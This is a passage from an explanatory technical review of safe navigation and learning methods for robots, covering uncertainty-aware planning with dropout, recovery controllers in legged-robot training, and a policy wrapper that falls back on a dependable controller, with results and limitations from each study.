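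Using this method for navigation would require recorded failures. Collecting fifty of them is acceptable with a USB connector, but may not be when each failure is a collision in a building. A simulator could provide the failures, although the thresholds would then depend on how well it matched the building.

### Planning with uncertain networks

A robot can also account for uncertainty while choosing a plan, instead of waiting for an alarm. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) combine a learned policy and critic with a planner that looks about a second ahead. They tested the system on a small rally car with a laser scanner and on a model aeroplane with a depth camera.

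The planner simulates 1,024 trajectories at a time, with random variation in how the robot moves. Each trajectory also uses a different dropout selection, which requires no extra passes because the planner already runs the networks for every trajectory. It uses the results to calculate upper limits on the plan's expected cost and on its probability of violating a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. Each limit should hold with 95 per cent confidence. For the aeroplane, the planner looks for a plan whose upper limit on the probability of a violation is at most 10 per cent.

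The aeroplane's planner starts from a plan proposed by the learned policy. If that plan would violate a constraint, the planner starts from its previous plan instead. This is also a fallback, but it is triggered by a predicted violation rather than by high variance.

Polevoy and colleagues tested the limits in the car simulation by comparing them with another 1,024 simulated trajectories. When the planner used dropout, the expected cost never exceeded its limit. Without dropout, it exceeded the limit in 65 per cent of planning steps. Dropout made less difference to the limit on violations, which was exceeded in 0.34 per cent of steps with dropout and 1.45 per cent without it. This is probably because violations depend mainly on the car's motion and the obstacles it has measured, and much less on the critic.

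However, the comparison uses trajectories from the same models that the planner uses. If dropout underestimates the uncertainty, it does so on both sides, so the limits will still appear to hold. Polevoy and colleagues say the approach would benefit from calibrating the uncertainty estimates and possibly bounding them.

Tests on real vehicles provide more independent evidence.

| Vehicle | Courses | Policy alone: success | Policy alone: violations | With planner: success | With planner: violations |
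| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 20 | 85% | 15% | 95% | 0% |
| Car, networks trained with the wrong wheelbase | 20 | 70% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Aeroplane | 10 | 40% | – | 80% | – |

The planner prevented all the car's violations, even when the networks had learned to drive a car of the wrong length and only the planner used the correct one. In that test, the car got stuck on a fifth of the courses, so caution sometimes kept it from reaching its destination. Having no violations on twenty courses is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14 per cent.

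These tests show the benefit of the whole planner, which also measures the distance to obstacles and models the vehicle's motion, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from dropout.

### How a fallback can make things worse

Even a good alarm cannot prevent a collision if the fallback fails. In the earlier example, the alarm went off on 90 of 100 dangerous steps and on 495 safe ones. Suppose every dangerous step leads to a collision unless the fallback prevents it, and the fallback sometimes causes a collision on an otherwise safe step.

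| Fallback | Failures after correct alarms | Failures after false alarms | Total collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 100 |
| Reliable | 10% | 0% | 19 |
| Weak | 30% | 5% | 62 |
| Poor | 30% | 15% | 111 |

With the poor fallback, the robot has more collisions than with no alarm. The fallback prevents 63 collisions but causes 74, because false alarms often put it in control.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) used a recovery controller on simulated legged robots. It took over whenever a robot's height and tilt left a safe region, so the trigger did not depend on an uncertainty estimate. The controller restored balance in 97 to 100 per cent of attempts for two of the robots, but in only 70 to 91 per cent for a four-legged robot called Ant.

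They compared standard PPO, which had no recovery controller, with two established recovery methods they adapted to PPO. The table gives averages over ten training runs for Ant.

| Method | Falls during training | Final reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no recovery | 37,600 | 259 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 51,987 | 76 |
| Safe Legged, adapted | 55,202 | 70 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 | 2,698 |

The two adapted methods led to 38 and 47 per cent more falls than using no recovery controller, although the numbers varied considerably between runs. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute the extra falls to a vicious circle in which the robot keeps leaving the safe region, recovery keeps failing, and the policy never learns to stay inside.

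SafeExplorer uses the same unreliable controller but changes how the policy learns from it. It leaves the recovery controller's actions out of the policy gradient, whereas an ordinary update treats them as if the policy had chosen them. It separately trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only when a recovery has succeeded. All ten training runs reached the success threshold for Ant with this restriction on imitation, compared with at most two of ten without it.

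The policy therefore learned to depend less on the recovery controller. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched it off after training, Ant fell 90 times in their evaluation, compared with 939 times for the PPO policy. A method that limits the expected number of falls without using a recovery controller had about as few falls in training as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward.

The robot also fell while the recovery controller was being trained. Counting those falls reduces SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO on Ant from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2.

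With another simulated robot, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before using it in training. For a robot in a building, engineers could start the fallback from many positions where the alarm goes off and count the collisions. They should include false alarms, since these may cause most of the takeovers.

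### Triggering the fallback without an uncertainty estimate

A robot may not need an uncertainty estimate if it has a fallback that is known to work. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) assumes that the engineer already has a slow but dependable controller that reaches the goal from any starting point. At each step, the method uses a learned policy's critic to choose between that policy and the controller.

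The method starts by storing the critic's initial value estimate. The learned policy acts only if a new estimate exceeds the stored value by a set margin, and the new estimate then replaces the stored value. Otherwise the fallback acts. For example, with a stored value of 40 and a margin of 0.5, an estimate of 41 gives control to the learned policy and becomes the new stored value. If the next estimate is 41.2, the fallback acts because the estimate is below 41.5.

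Because critics' estimates are sometimes wrong, the learned policy also has a random chance to act even when the value has not risen enough. This chance shrinks at every step. Once the robot reaches the goal, the fallback normally keeps control.

Malaniya and colleagues prove that the combination reaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback. The proof works because the learned policy can act only a limited number of times. If the stored value starts at 40 and the critic's estimates cannot exceed 50, a margin of 0.5 allows at most 20 such moves. If the probability of a random exception starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent at each step, there will be at most 100 exceptions on average. After the last of these moves, only the fallback acts, and its guarantee holds from wherever the robot is.

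The proof requires only that the critic's estimates have an upper limit, which the engineer can impose by capping them. The critic doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated. This is a much weaker requirement than those of the other methods, because a bad critic affects how efficiently the robot reaches its goal but not whether it eventually does.

However, the guarantee covers only reaching the goal. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints. The assumption about the fallback also excludes accidents that the robot cannot recover from, since no controller can get a broken robot to the goal.

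If the goal lies behind a glass door and the camera shows an open corridor, the critic's estimate will probably rise as the robot approaches. This trigger would then leave the learned policy in control just when the robot needs the fallback. SEVI's trigger would respond if its critic predicted danger or its prediction was uncertain, but not if the glass left no trace in the sensor data. The robot would then need another sensor, such as a bumper or an ultrasonic rangefinder, to detect the door.
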